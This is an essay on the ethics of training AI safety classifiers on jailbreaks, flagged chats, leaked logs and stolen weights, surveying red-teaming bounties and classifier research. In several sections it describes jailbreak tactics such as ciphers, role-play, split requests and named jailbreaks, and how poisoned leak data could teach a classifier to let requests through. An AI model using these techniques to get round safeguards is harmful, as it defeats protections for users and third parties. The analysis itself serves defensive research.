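# The ethics of training AI safety defences on attack and misuse data

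## What attack data is and how it reaches a safety system

Attack data is any record or product of an attempt to misuse, break or steal an AI system, once someone uses it, or considers using it, to train a defence. Examples include a typed request for help with a crime, a prompt that circulates on a forum because it gets past a chatbot's rules, and a stolen copy of the chatbot itself. Developers want this material because their defences are also machine-learning systems, which learn from examples. But other people made the examples for their own reasons, and many never agreed to have their words or work used in training.

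### Models, weights and jailbreaks

A language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write. Anthropic's *Model training notice*, a lay account of how the company trains its Claude models, divides training into two steps. During pre-training, the model processes text until it can predict the likely next word in a sequence. During post-training, people rate the model's answers and developers give it examples of the answers they want, which makes it useful and, within limits, safe.

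Training produces a set of weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each unit in the model's network acts on the next. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, inspect what happens inside it, and retrain it until it refuses very little.

A jailbreak is an input written to make a model produce something its safety rules forbid. Some jailbreaks put the request in cipher or in a language that was rare in the training text; others spread it over several harmless-looking questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that many leading models now resist most of the familiar methods, but that people keep finding new ones. It calls the result a "cat and mouse" game and explains it partly by developers' need for specific examples of a failure to train against, which means that someone has to supply an attack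 that worked.

### What attack data can train

Refusal training changes the main model's weights. The developer collects or creates attacks, pairs each with the answer the model should give, and trains the model on the pairs. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (Jiang, Rao and colleagues, 2024) presents an open dataset of 262,000 prompt-and-answer pairs built for this purpose. Some of the prompts are harmless but look like jailbreaks, because a model trained only on attacks tends to start refusing harmless requests.

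A safety classifier works beside the main model, scores its inputs or outputs for harm, and can block or flag them. Often it is a second, smaller language model. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used two. The input classifier scored the user's prompt, and the output classifier scored the answer as the model wrote it, stopping the answer if the score passed a threshold. But the output classifier could miss a harmful reply written in a code that the prompt had set up, because it did not process the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore tried a single classifier that scores the reply together with the prompt, and their testers found less than half as many serious breaches per attempt. Both teams relied heavily on synthetic data, meaning training examples written by a model rather than taken from real people,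 which raises the question of how much real attack data a developer needs.

Another kind of classifier uses the main model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model produces as it processes text. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned coefficient, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The probe needs very little extra computing because the main model has already done most of it. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a system in which a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a heavier classifier. This system adds roughly 1% to the computing required, compared with 23.7% for the company's earlier version. Building a probe requires access to the model's activations, and therefore either its weights or the cooperation of whoever has them.

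Some misuse does not show in any single exchange. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations on one prompt in the hope that one gets through, and a spying or extortion campaign may consist of requests that each look like ordinary programming. Account-level misuse detection looks for patterns across many requests, so the provider has to keep them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives this as the reason for a rule, in force since June 9, 2026, that the company keeps prompts and answers from its most capable class of models for 30 days. With some exceptions, the rule also applies to customers who had been on zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider does not store prompts or answers after processing. Account-level detection probably burdens innocent users more than any of the other defences, since the provider has to store their traffic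 along with everyone else's.

### Who makes the data, and what they agreed to

Consent is clearest in red-teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people through HackerOne, a platform where companies pay outsiders to find security flaws, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked across ten forbidden questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered vetted specialists $25,000 for the first prompt to draw out answers to all five of its biology questions, and a non-disclosure agreement covered everything they typed and found. Public exercises have looser entry requirements. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a pilot for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology with 457 participants, whose qualifying round was open to any US resident aged eighteen or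 over. Participants in all three programmes knew that the organisers wanted their attacks.

Attack data also comes from games in which people compete to jailbreak models. On the Gray Swan Arena, a site run by a security company, entrants attack models from many developers for rankings and prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that one competition there, sponsored by the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI companies, drew 464 participants and produced 271,588 chats and 8,648 successful attacks. Every entrant grants Gray Swan and its partners an irrevocable, worldwide licence to use and share the submission "for any purpose". The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes safety tests by Gray Swan's automated attacker, a set of models trained partly on techniques from the Arena, which made up to 200 attempts in each scenario. Entrants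 may therefore have helped to train an automated attacker, which the licence allows but probably few of them had in mind.

A flagged conversation is a user's exchange that an automated system or a person has marked as a possible breach of the usage rules. Its author wanted something from the model and was not taking part in a test. What the author agreed to is whatever the terms of service contained, and those differ between companies:

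- Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists a safety flag as a ground for training use in its own right, separate from the user's choice to allow training. The company's privacy policy, in the wording recorded by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents, applies this even to users who have opted out.
- Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026), the company may train on individuals' chats unless they opt out, and on business customers' data only if they opt in. OpenAI's *Your data* adds a reservation for severe risks: after written notice, the company may withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer and have people review flagged content. That is a power to investigate, which is not the same as permission to train.

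Flagged conversations also reach people the user never dealt with. Jiang and colleagues took two large collections of real chatbot logs, selected the conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged, and filtered them down to about 16,850 prompts that had led to harmful answers. They found about 105,000 instances of some 5,700 distinct jailbreak tactics in these prompts, and used the tactics to write new training examples.

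People publish jailbreaks on forums for sport, for reputation or for use. Sharma and colleagues name two well-known ones, "Do Anything Now" and "God-Mode". Anyone can read a public post, but its author has made no agreement with the developer who copies it. The same team also gave a model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and had it write new attacks, so an author's idea can end up in a training set without their wording.

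Leaked and hacked databases are data of illicit origin, meaning data obtained by violating a law or a right or by breaching a security barrier, whoever now holds it. An intruder who copies a chatbot company's logs wrongs both the company and its users, who agreed at most to the company's own terms. The intruder has no permission to pass on, so a developer who downloads the file from a public site has no more right to it than the intruder, even if the developer took no part in the break-in. Such logs attract defenders because they record what attackers and ordinary users typed when they did not expect outsiders to read it.

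The obvious victim of weight theft is the model's developer. Someone with the stolen weights could read the model's internal states, search it for weaknesses that similar models may share, or remove its refusals and have it write harmful examples to train a classifier. Sharma and colleagues generated such examples with a "helpful-only" model, which had no harmlessness training. Weight theft differs from distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers while the weights stay on the owner's servers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports a US government warning that six China-based firms had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on a large scale.

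Some material is illegal even to possess, above all images of child sexual abuse. Offenders make these images, and the children in them did not and could not consent. AI companies hold such images because users upload them. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* explains that the law requires the company to report apparent abuse material, and that it keeps flagged images for manual review and reporting even when a customer has zero data retention. A duty to report an image does not by itself permit anyone to train a detector on it.

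### One classifier, four batches

Suppose a developer is building a classifier to block requests for help breaking into other people's computers and accounts. Four batches of training material are available.

1. Flagged chats from the developer's own users. Some of the authors are criminals, some are security students, and some had switched off training in their settings.
2. Forum jailbreaks, which an employee copied from public boards.
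3. A leaked database of a rival chatbot's logs, posted online by an intruder, with names and e-mail addresses still in it.
4. A stolen model: another company's weights, with the refusals removed, which a stranger is offering to the developer.

In one exchange from the leaked database, a man asks how to get into his former wife's e-mail, the chatbot refuses, and he gets the answer with a jailbreak. The record is evidence of a wrong against her. It is also his private speech, and perhaps his property. Gray Swan's *Terms of Service* (2024), for instance, let users keep ownership of what they type but allow the company to use it to improve its services. The exchange may also be the best training example in the batch, because it shows how a real attacker phrased his request and what he tried after the refusal. His former wife might want the record destroyed, or she might want it used to stop similar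 attempts. The developer doesn't know which, and probably couldn't ask her without reading more of the file.

### Three objections

People who object to training on that record may have quite different complaints in mind.

One moral objection to using the logs is that an intruder stole them. The usual term for this is taint, the objection to using something because of a wrong in its origin, apart from any new harm the use causes. Philosophers have tried to ground it in what beneficiaries owe to victims, or in the idea that users condone or encourage the wrong. The developer cannot answer this objection by handling the logs carefully, because the theft has already happened.

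Other complaints are about new harm that using the data may cause. Employees who read the leaked logs intrude again on the people in them, and a model trained on the logs may reproduce a name or phrase. Paying for a stolen model rewards the thief and may fund another theft. Even data that was obtained properly can lead to harm, as when a developer publishes a volunteer's jailbreak before anyone has fixed the weakness it exploits. Developers can reduce these harms by removing names, limiting who reads the files and refusing to pay thieves.

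Contracts and laws can also forbid training on some data. If a customer has a contract for zero data retention, training on that customer's chats breaks the contract, even if the chats wronged nobody and the training hurts nobody. The customer can remove this objection by agreeing to the use, but no private person can waive a criminal prohibition, so abuse images need separate treatment from everything else on the list.

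The four batches do not raise these complaints equally. The leaked database raises all of them. The main problem with the stolen model is the theft, since its weights are not a record of anyone's conversations, but taking it from the stranger may also encourage more thefts and break the law. For the flagged chats, the complaints depend almost entirely on what the company told its users. The forum jailbreaks may well be the least objectionable, unless whoever wrote a prompt had used it on somebody before posting it.

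## Establishing where the data came from and who was wronged

Before anyone can judge the taint on a batch of attack data, they have to find out what happened to it. Most of what matters comes out of five questions, best taken in this order:

1. Who did the wrong? There may be several wrongdoers, at fault in different ways. *how to throw the race*, an article on research with sensitive online data, distinguishes third parties who obtain or disclose such data maliciously from those who do it through negligence or ignorance. When an intruder walks into an unprotected database, the owner may be at fault too.
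2. Whom did they wrong? The victims may be the people described in the data, the organisation that held it, or people who appear nowhere in it.
3. Is the wrong over? A break-in ends when the intruder leaves, but the victims stay exposed for as long as the file is online.
4. Did the present user have a hand in it? Someone who orders or pays for a theft shares responsibility for it. Someone who comes across the proceeds later is in a different position. *The ‘Ethical’ COVID-19 Vaccine is the One that Preserves Lives* argues that, under current codes of research ethics, a causal link to an earlier wrong does not suffice to make present research unethical.
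5. Does the data exist only because of the wrong?

Wrongdoing can create data or only give outsiders access to it. Nazi scientists immersed prisoners in icy water and recorded measurements that would not otherwise exist. A chatbot company's logs would exist even if nobody had stolen them, so a developer who wants them may have an honest way to get similar records, such as asking the company.

For the four batches in the hacking-classifier example, the answers look roughly like this:

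| | Flagged chats | Forum jailbreaks | Leaked database | Stolen model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who did the wrong? | Users who attempted crimes or knowingly broke the rules; perhaps nobody in the students' chats | Often nobody; sometimes an author who used the prompt against someone | The intruder, perhaps a careless rival company, and some of the users in the logs | The thief, and anyone who knowingly passes the weights on |
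| To whom? | The developer and any intended target | The maker of the chatbot and any target | The rival, its users, and people the users wrote about | The company that trained the model, and victims of whatever people do with the copy |
| Is it over? | The attempt usually is; a target may still be in danger | The prompt works for new readers until someone fixes the weakness | Not while copies stay online | Not while the stranger keeps a copy |
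| Did the developer have a hand in it? | Not in the attempt, though its own model may have helped | No, unless it paid for or encouraged the posts | Not in the break-in, but downloading makes one more copy | Not in the theft, but accepting the offer gives the stranger a customer |
| Does the data exist only because of the wrong? | The criminals' chats do; the students' chats do not | Usually not | No, but outsiders have it only because of the break-in | The original model does not; the copy without refusals does |

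The developer could also wrong its own users by training on their chats. If a safety flag overrides a user's choice to switch off training, and the developer's terms didn't warn of this, training on the flagged chats would wrong that user, whatever they had typed.

### Whether a jailbreak wrongs anyone

The first two columns depend on whether writing a jailbreak wrongs anyone. A jailbreak is a request, which the model may refuse. Whether it wrongs anyone depends mostly on what the writer wanted and what they did with the model's answer.

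Nearly every jailbreak breaks the provider's terms of service, but that is not automatically a crime. *How Internet Contracts Impact Research* (2020) concluded that breaching the terms of a website anyone can join no longer carried much risk of liability under the main US computer-crime statute. It found the risk less clear for sites that restrict who can log in. Morally, the breach is a broken promise, though a weak one. Waldek, Ballsun-Stanton and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Conundrums*, cite a study of 543 internet users, most of whom ignored the terms or stayed on the page "just long enough to scroll to the 'accept' button". If a click like that barely binds the user, then breaking the terms is a slight wrong. But the same click would then also give developers only weak permission to train on the conversation, and many rely on it for that.

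Some breaches do place a real burden on the company affected. *Digital Trespass* describes researchers who gathered data from PatientsLikeMe, an online patient community, without authorisation. The company's security staff had to work out which accounts were bots and whose data the researchers had accessed, and the company then notified the affected members. An automated campaign of jailbreak attempts could burden a developer in much the same way, but one person casually trying a prompt does not.

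Many people jailbreak a chatbot just to see whether they can. If one of them gets instructions the chatbot was meant to withhold, reads them and does nothing more, it is hard to name a victim. Posting the working prompt is more serious, because readers with worse motives can use it before the developer fixes the weakness.

The same concern limits what counts as good-faith research. *Ethical issues in research using datasets of illicit origin* (Thomas, Pastrana and colleagues, 2017) discusses a case from 2010, in which a group called Goatse Security found that an AT&T web service would return an iPad owner's e-mail address to anyone who supplied the device's ID number. The group collected 114,000 addresses and passed them to the news site Gawker, and one member was later sentenced to 41 months in prison. Thomas and colleagues accept that looking for flaws without permission can be ethical,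 since it helps the owner prevent attacks. They object that the group took far more personal data than it needed to prove the flaw, and that it shared the data and the method with others without telling AT&T. By that standard, someone who jailbreaks a model uninvited wrongs nobody if they stop once the weakness is clear and report it to the developer, but has a much weaker claim to be doing research if they extract everything the model will give and immediately publish the prompt.

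An attempted crime is different because the main victim is someone outside the conversation. The man who used a jailbreak to ask a chatbot how to get into his former wife's e-mail was trying to wrong her, and would have been even if the model had refused him every time.

A developer can seldom tell from a prompt's text which of these people wrote it. A security student and a stalker can paste the same words from the same forum. The developer could look through the rest of the account for clues, but that would mean reading more private conversations to decide whether it may use one of them. Most collections of flagged chats will probably continue to contain prompts from a mix of these people.

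### When the developer is the party attacked

In many jailbreak logs, the developer is the target of the attack, so the objection that the data is tainted is unusually weak. Security researchers have long kept comparable records using honeypots, which are decoy servers set up to attract and record attacks. The log comes from the defender's own machine, so using it doesn't depend on anyone's data having been stolen. The defender benefits from a wrong done to itself, like a shopkeeper who studies footage of a burglary at his shop before choosing a new lock.

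Unlike a honeypot, a chatbot has ordinary customers, and some flagged chats will be theirs. Attack logs can also contain third parties' data. *Beyond the Leak* (2025) uses honeypots to study how attackers exploit stolen credentials, and a log of such attempts may hold the real passwords of people who had nothing to do with the attack. Researchers treat this risk differently. *A 4-month dataset of interactive SSH honeypot logs and command payloads* (2026) keeps every username and password exactly as the decoy server received it, and states that the work involved no human subjects. *Mapping Cyber Bot Behaviors* (2025) anonymises the network addresses in its recorded traffic.

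Thomas and colleagues describe a case in which the attacking machines belonged to victims. In 2012 an anonymous person scanned the whole internet with a botnet, a network of 420,000 devices hijacked through their default passwords. Malécot and Inoue found traces of the scan in records from their own monitoring equipment, and then realised that the addresses in them had belonged to hijacked devices with weak passwords. Publishing the list would have shown other criminals where to find easy targets, so the researchers kept it confidential.

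A jailbreak log also needs to be checked for people wronged other than the developer. It may contain a former wife's address, a colleague's password, or a few hundred lines of an employer's code. The developer can forgive an attack on itself, but not on the former wife's behalf.

### How researchers review data of illicit origin

Academics faced these problems before AI developers did, mostly when working with leaked passwords and data from hacked websites. Thomas and colleagues, at the University of Cambridge, count data as illicit in origin if someone exploited a vulnerability to get it, its owner disclosed it by accident, or a person with access leaked it without authority. They examined 28 works involving such data, more than 20 of them peer-reviewed, and noted how the researchers defended their use of it.

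One common defence was that others had already published on the same data. Thomas and colleagues call this a poor argument, since the earlier work may have been unethical and the new work may do something different. They are almost as critical of the defence that the data is public. The Research Whisperer's *ethics in an age of data breaches* (2018) quotes several versions of it from studies of Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, whose user records hackers released in 2015. One team wrote that attorneys it consulted believed the data was permissible to use because it was now in the public domain. Thomas and colleagues answer that new techniques can identify people who were not identifiable from the public file alone, and that publication does not remove the need for an ethics review.

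Even data that people posted themselves raises the problem. Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues (2026), in *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable*, treat public availability as the starting point for ethical reasoning. They cite a survey in which 61.2% of Twitter users did not know that researchers study tweets. They also draw on the Association of Internet Researchers' guidelines, under which anyone reusing a dataset should check whether it is explicitly open for research, whether any original consent covers the new use, and whether the people in it could conceivably object. Forum jailbreaks would often fail the consent check. They might still pass the last check, because someone who posts a prompt for others to copy has less reason to object when it is copied.

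Thomas and colleagues give three other defences conditional approval:

- The use causes no additional harm. This can be true if the researchers identify nobody and store the data securely. It fails for images of child abuse, where every viewing counts as a further abuse of the victim.
- Criminals already use the data, so defenders need it too. This may justify the use if the defence reduces harm without creating a greater one.
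- The research is impossible without the data. This might be a good justification if the public benefits enough and nobody suffers additional harm.

The safeguards they counted were secure storage, privacy (not trying to identify people and not revealing identities) and controlled sharing (releasing only partial or anonymised data, or making recipients sign an agreement). Privacy was among the most common, and they suggest this is because it is easy. Only four papers discussed controlled sharing. Some researchers had re-released leaked databases from criminal forums, including private information. Of the 28 works, 24 did not mention an ethics board, two reported an exemption, and two had approval because they also ran surveys or similar studies of their own.

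Boustead and Herr (2020), in *Analyzing the Ethical Implications of Research Using Leaked Data*, begin by saying that reviewers should find out how the data was collected, how it got out and who spread it. Information given in confidence may still be private after a thief posts it, so they want reviewers to be "extraordinarily hesitant" to treat a leak of identifiable private information as public. They also ask whether the leaker had a reason to alter the files or release only some of them. For a classifier, tampering is a security problem as well as a scientific one, because an attacker who expects developers to train on a leak could plant examples that teach the classifier to let certain requests through.

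Their approach also includes fairness. People who use services with poor security, or who cannot opt out of data collection, are more likely to have their data leaked, and they then carry the risks of research that benefits others. A developer who trains on a rival's leaked logs would be using data from the customers of whichever company protected them worst.

Ienca and Vayena (2021), in *Is it ethical to use hacked data in scientific research?*, hold that such research is ethically problematic even where it is lawful, and that researchers need to justify each exception. The Register's *Is it OK to use stolen data?* (2021) summarises their six requirements:

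1. Uniqueness: the researchers can show that they could not have collected the data by conventional methods.
2. Risk and benefit: the research has high social value, and its benefits clearly outweigh the possible harms.
3. Consent: people whom the data identifies give explicit and informed consent. If that is impossible, the research goes ahead only if the risk is minimal and the benefits are obvious.
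4. Traceability: the researchers keep a record of how and where they obtained all the data.
5. Privacy: they state openly when they have used identifiable data without consent, and explain how they protected the people in it.
6. Review: an institutional review board or similar ethics committee examines the project.

Ienca gives a different list in the ETH News interview *We have to ask ourselves what to do with hacked data*. It replaces consent with a condition that the research must not put anyone at greater risk than the hack already has. No developer could get consent from everyone in a leaked chatbot database, but a careful one might be able to show that it had added little risk.

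Waldek and colleagues applied all six requirements to two hacked datasets, from the neo-fascist forum Iron March and the social network Gab, in a project on how violent extremists behave online before they act. Their Australian university's ethics committee approved the project and waived consent. Asking more than 1,500 Iron March users for permission would have meant identifying them, which could distress people who had since left the movement and expose the researchers to harassment. The team judged the data unique, partly because Iron March users seemed unconcerned that academics, journalists or police might be watching.

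Two crowdfunding researchers, Poor and Davidson, instead decided not to use data hacked from the funding site Patreon in 2015. Waldek and colleagues quote their reason: "we want this data but we don't need it". They could collect most of what they wanted from Patreon's public pages, without the risk of opening private messages by mistake.

The Iron March data was irreplaceable largely because the people who wrote it thought nobody was looking, and the same is true of leaked chatbot logs. The more private users believed their conversations to be, the more easily the logs meet the uniqueness requirement and the worse the intrusion is. A developer should therefore be wary of treating uniqueness alone as a strong justification for using such data.

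Douglas (2018), in *Should Internet Researchers Use Ill-Gotten Information?*, argues that internet researchers face the same problems as researchers in other fields who obtain or use ill-gotten information. He applies the existing arguments both to people who gather information about the internet themselves and to those who take data from questionable or unknown sources. If he is right, older arguments about tainted knowledge also apply to jailbreak logs, which do not need an ethics of their own. The hard part is then establishing the facts those arguments apply to.

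### What these methods miss when a company trains a product

All of these methods assume a study that will be published, usually with an ethics board involved. A company may have no such board. In the United States, as Boustead and Herr explain, the federal rules on human subjects apply only to research at federally funded institutions, and they exempt some work on publicly available records. Ienca thinks a professional committee should decide whether a project meets his conditions, because researchers should not judge their own case. A developer reviewing its own jailbreak logs would be doing just that, as both the injured party and the one who stands to gain.

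Ienca holds scientists to more than the law because he regards science as a special practice that demands high standards of integrity. A company that sells a product still has only a weak case for doing no more than the law requires, since the woman in the leaked log has the same complaint whoever reads about her. If the company argued that the standards of science didn't apply to it, it would also lose any allowance that people make for science. *Automatic detection of problem-gambling signs from online texts using large language models* (2024), for which researchers scraped a public forum without asking its users, lists a non-commercial purpose among the conditions for doing so.

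Another difficulty is publication, which Thomas and colleagues include, along with reproducibility, in their test of public interest. A developer has a good reason to keep attack data secret, because attackers would learn from it. The developer would need a substitute for publication, perhaps an outside auditor who can inspect the data and the reasoning without releasing either.

The methods' criteria for who counts as a victim also suit universities better than companies. Thomas and colleagues note that ethics reviews generally consider harm to people or the environment, but not to corporations. Under that rule, a review would leave out the main victim of a stolen model and the developer whose system the jailbreakers attacked.

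A classifier can also wrong people who were never in its training data. It stays in use after the study is over, and someone who happens to write like the attackers in the training set may find harmless requests blocked. Waldek and colleagues could promise to replace usernames and to redact or paraphrase any post they had to quote, but these steps don't help that person. Boustead and Herr come closest to this problem when they warn against training an algorithm on leaked messages to identify LGBTQ people from their writing. The published methods mostly protect the people in the dataset and do little for the people the trained system is later used on.

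A company's use is not always worse than a university's. Thomas and colleagues contrast two websites built on leaked passwords. LeakedSource sold them to anyone until the authorities arrested its operators. Have I Been Pwned never gives out passwords and warns people when their own details have leaked. A safety classifier is closer in purpose to Have I Been Pwned, but an important difference is that it mostly helps people other than those whose data it was trained on.

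### When nobody can trace the data

Sometimes these questions can't be answered because the source is hidden. Boustead and Herr give the example of Russian intelligence organisations, which used WikiLeaks to release stolen files without revealing where the files came from. Waldek and colleagues note that researchers can detect a hacker's changes to a dataset more easily than omissions. They recorded how they had obtained their own data and how far removed they were from the original thefts, but decided that this alone did not make using the data ethical. A jailbreak posted on a forum is even harder to trace, because the person who posted it under a nickname may have copied it from another site or from somebody's leaked chats.

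Repackaging also hides where data came from. Jiang and colleagues documented how they derived synthetic examples from flagged chats, but a developer who downloads only the finished examples could easily forget that they came from real users' conversations. Later users also tend to reuse the first user's excuse. Pennekamp and colleagues looked at 35 papers that use a citation dataset extracted from a large archive of scientific preprints. Most had no ethics section, and one argued that no new data had been collected. Even after a dataset's makers withdraw it, people can keep using copies without ever hearing of the withdrawal.

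Documentation has also sometimes been lost or never existed. The 2012 internet scan came with an anonymous author's account of how it was done. According to Slashdot's *Internet Census 2012 Data Examined*, a team in Germany found the data authentic but without enough metadata to verify several of the author's claims. Standard provenance documents would not have solved this because, as Pennekamp and colleagues point out, they depend on an identifiable creator who can state where the data came from and what it is for.

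Reviewers can make the opposite mistake and treat a missing record as proof of wrongdoing. Thomas and colleagues found that none of the studies of criminal forums mentioned safeguards, but cautioned that research without enough ethical discussion "may still be ethical". A checklist based on their paper, the University of Wolverhampton's *Toward Ethical Research Using Datasets of Illicit Origin*, presents this finding as showing that none of that research was ethical.

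When a developer can't trace a batch of data, treating it as clean would reward people for not asking where data came from, while treating it as stolen would rule out most forum jailbreaks, many of which wronged nobody. It seems more sensible to base the proof of origin required on what the data contains. A prompt that tells a chatbot to play a character without rules can go into the training set with little evidence of its source. A file of private messages with names in it needs a known history, and a developer who can't establish one should not use the file.

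## Training the defence and measuring what real attacks add

Most accounts of when people may use data of illicit origin include need as a condition. A developer who claims to need attack data may mean that its classifier would fail without the data, that the classifier would work a little better with it, or that real attacks cost less than the alternatives. The last two are much weaker reasons for using wrongly obtained records. To tell which claim is true, a reviewer has to know how developers build a classifier and what happens when they leave real attacks out.

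### From written policy to working classifier

The steps below follow Sharma and colleagues' account of their Constitutional Classifiers, with notes on where real attacks can enter.

1. Policy: the developer writes down in ordinary language what the classifier should block and what it should allow. One of the team's policies blocks help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals and allows explanations of school chemistry.
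2. Labelled examples: a helpful-only model writes requests in every category of the policy, with harmful and harmless answers, and another model removes accidental refusals. Real attacks can enter as training examples in their own right or as seeds, which a model imitates to write new examples.
3. Augmentation: models translate and paraphrase the examples and rewrite them using known jailbreak techniques. If the developer learned a technique from somebody's attack, that attack is also a seed.
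4. Training: the developer adjusts a language model until its scores match the labels.
5. Threshold: the developer chooses the score above which the classifier blocks. This requires harmless text, to see how many false alarms each threshold would cause.
6. Testing: the developer tries the classifier on attacks that were not in its training data and on ordinary conversations. Real attacks are useful here even if the training used none.
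7. Updating: when a new attack gets through, the developer adds examples of it and retrains.

Developers can start without real attacks. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes a pipeline in which 74 open-source models write pairs of examples using only a definition of each risk. One example in each pair is risky, and the other is harmless but shares much of its wording. The pipeline uses seeds only at the next stage.

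When Sharma and colleagues added harmless examples generated from the list of permitted topics, robustness improved by over 40%, probably because the classifier could then better distinguish chemistry homework from weapons work. They also used ordinary requests and answers, which they collected from outside contractors and not from Claude's users.

The output classifier is harder to train because it has to act before the model finishes its answer. At each token (a word or part of one), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and training penalises wrong estimates at every token. During training, the team gradually switched from each token's own score to the highest score so far. This matches deployment, where the classifier cannot restart an answer it has stopped.

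If the developer will accept false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts, it scores 1,000 harmless prompts and sets the threshold so that only the ten highest scores exceed it. For any accepted false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the score that a fraction 1 − α of the harmless prompts do not exceed.

### What classifiers achieve with synthetic training data

Sharma and colleagues tested their method on a version of Claude with a set of chemical-weapons questions. The classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to less than 5%. The team built the 5,681 attempts from techniques and text transformations kept out of the training data, and some of the jailbreaks were entirely new. The training data for these classifiers was synthetic, apart from the contractors' harmless material. The team used real users' conversations only to set the threshold, for which it chose the public WildChat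 collection, and to measure refusals.

The classifiers required 23.7% more computing and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations on Claude.ai. The burden is heavier for specialists, since the classifiers wrongly flagged 26% of a set of difficult but harmless chemistry questions.

The successor that Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026 did better on both counts. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries, and its computing overhead was 3.5% of the older design's. Paid testers made about 198,000 attempts to break it over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious weakness, but no jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. Testers had not found such a jailbreak for an intermediate version either, but experts outside the bounty programme later broke that version with automated tools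 and a lot of work.

To compare designs, the team used about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to get dangerous information. These came only from testers "whose exchanges were never used for classifier training", which suggests that other testers' exchanges were used for training alongside the synthetic data. The team suggests that training data closer to real traffic might produce better classifiers, but did not test this. More data of the same kind did not always help, since a linear probe trained on about a quarter of the examples did as well as one trained on more.

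These results make it hard to argue that a developer needs attacks that were stolen or collected without consent to build a strong classifier, but they do not show that developers can do without human attackers. In Sharma and colleagues' bounty programme, the most successful testers mostly reworded forbidden questions to sound innocent, or drew out very long answers that scored well with the automatic grader. Famous jailbreaks such as "God-Mode" were not among the successful attacks. The developers learned this from people who had agreed to attack the system, and the programme paid $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours of work, or about $20 an hour. A large company that can afford that rate can hardly claim that a leaked database is its only source of human attacks. Hired testers differ from criminals, however, because they work on questions the company has chosen and stop when they have earned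 the bounty.

### What real users' attacks have supplied

Before models could write convincing training examples, developers relied more on their own traffic. For the moderation tool that Markov and colleagues described in a 2023 paper, OpenAI sampled production traffic to find examples worth labelling. It also used some synthetic data. Sharma and colleagues credit that paper with showing how much data quality and active learning matter. In active learning, the developer chooses which examples to label next based on how much they would improve the current classifier.

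Jiang and colleagues built the WildTeaming dataset by disguising synthetic harmful requests with tactics that real people had used in chats. They read about 200 of their flagged prompts and named 35 tactics, such as role-play or dictating the first words of the answer. GPT-4 then searched the remaining prompts for these tactics and for new ones. To make training examples, a model rewrote direct harmful requests generated by GPT-4, using between two and seven randomly chosen tactics for each.

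Those people's prompts were more elaborate than most of those researchers had been using. They averaged 6.3 tactics each, compared with about four to five in prompts from three automated attack methods and about two in prompts from three older safety datasets. But the team had already discarded simple prompts that a lightly trained model would refuse, so the average overstates how elaborate ordinary misuse is. Prompts from a well-known collection of public jailbreaks averaged 6.6 tactics, so on this measure a developer would have gained little by reading private chats instead of public forums.

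Jiang and colleagues then trained a small Llama 2 model on the new examples. The percentages are the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Training data | Attacks built from the mined tactics | Separate set of public jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal examples | 71.0% | 66.0% |
| Older public safety data | 67.7% | 27.3% |
| New data, direct requests only | 57.5% | 43.7% |
| New data, with the mined tactics | 1.7% | 14.0% |

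The fall to 1.7% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test attacks used the same tactics as the training examples. The separate jailbreaks are a fairer test, and they still succeeded only about half as often after training on the new data as after training on the older data. The model clearly learned something from disguised requests that it did not learn from direct ones. The experiment can't show whether the disguises had to come from real users, because it didn't include a version of the model trained on tactics that another model had made up.

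Real attacks may be most useful after a classifier is deployed. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how quickly a defence can adapt to a new attack. They took six jailbreaking strategies, gave the defence one successful example of each, and had a language model write 1,000 variations per strategy, aimed at other harmful requests. They then retrained an input classifier on these variations and harmless chats. Attacks of the same kind became more than 240 times less likely to succeed, and altered versions of them more than 15 times less likely. Refusals of harmless requests barely rose. Generating more variations from each example helped a great deal.

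The "observed" attacks in this study came from running published attack software, and the altered versions still belonged to the same six strategies. The study also assumes that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak after it happens. It still weakens the case for collecting attack data in bulk. If one example can protect against a whole family of attacks, a developer needs to notice new attacks promptly but doesn't need to train on every flagged conversation in its records. It may be able to get the example from a tester, a forum post or a user who agrees to its use.

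### Comparing real, synthetic and human-written data

The most direct evidence comes from ablations, experiments in which researchers remove one kind of training data and retrain the classifier. Three studies of moderation classifiers include them: *WildGuard* (2024), *ExpGuard* (2026), which covers specialised subjects, and *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025), which includes a test based on the rules of the gaming platform Roblox. All three studies measure performance by F1, a score out of 100 that is high only if the classifier catches most harmful items and raises few false alarms.

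| Study | Data removed | Test | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WildGuard* | Real users' prompts | Real prompts to a chatbot | −10.3 |
| *ExpGuard* | Real users' prompts | Public test sets | −1.6 |
| *ExpGuard* | Real users' prompts | Its own specialist test | −0.1 |
| *ExpGuard* | Human-written examples | Public test sets | −4.4 |
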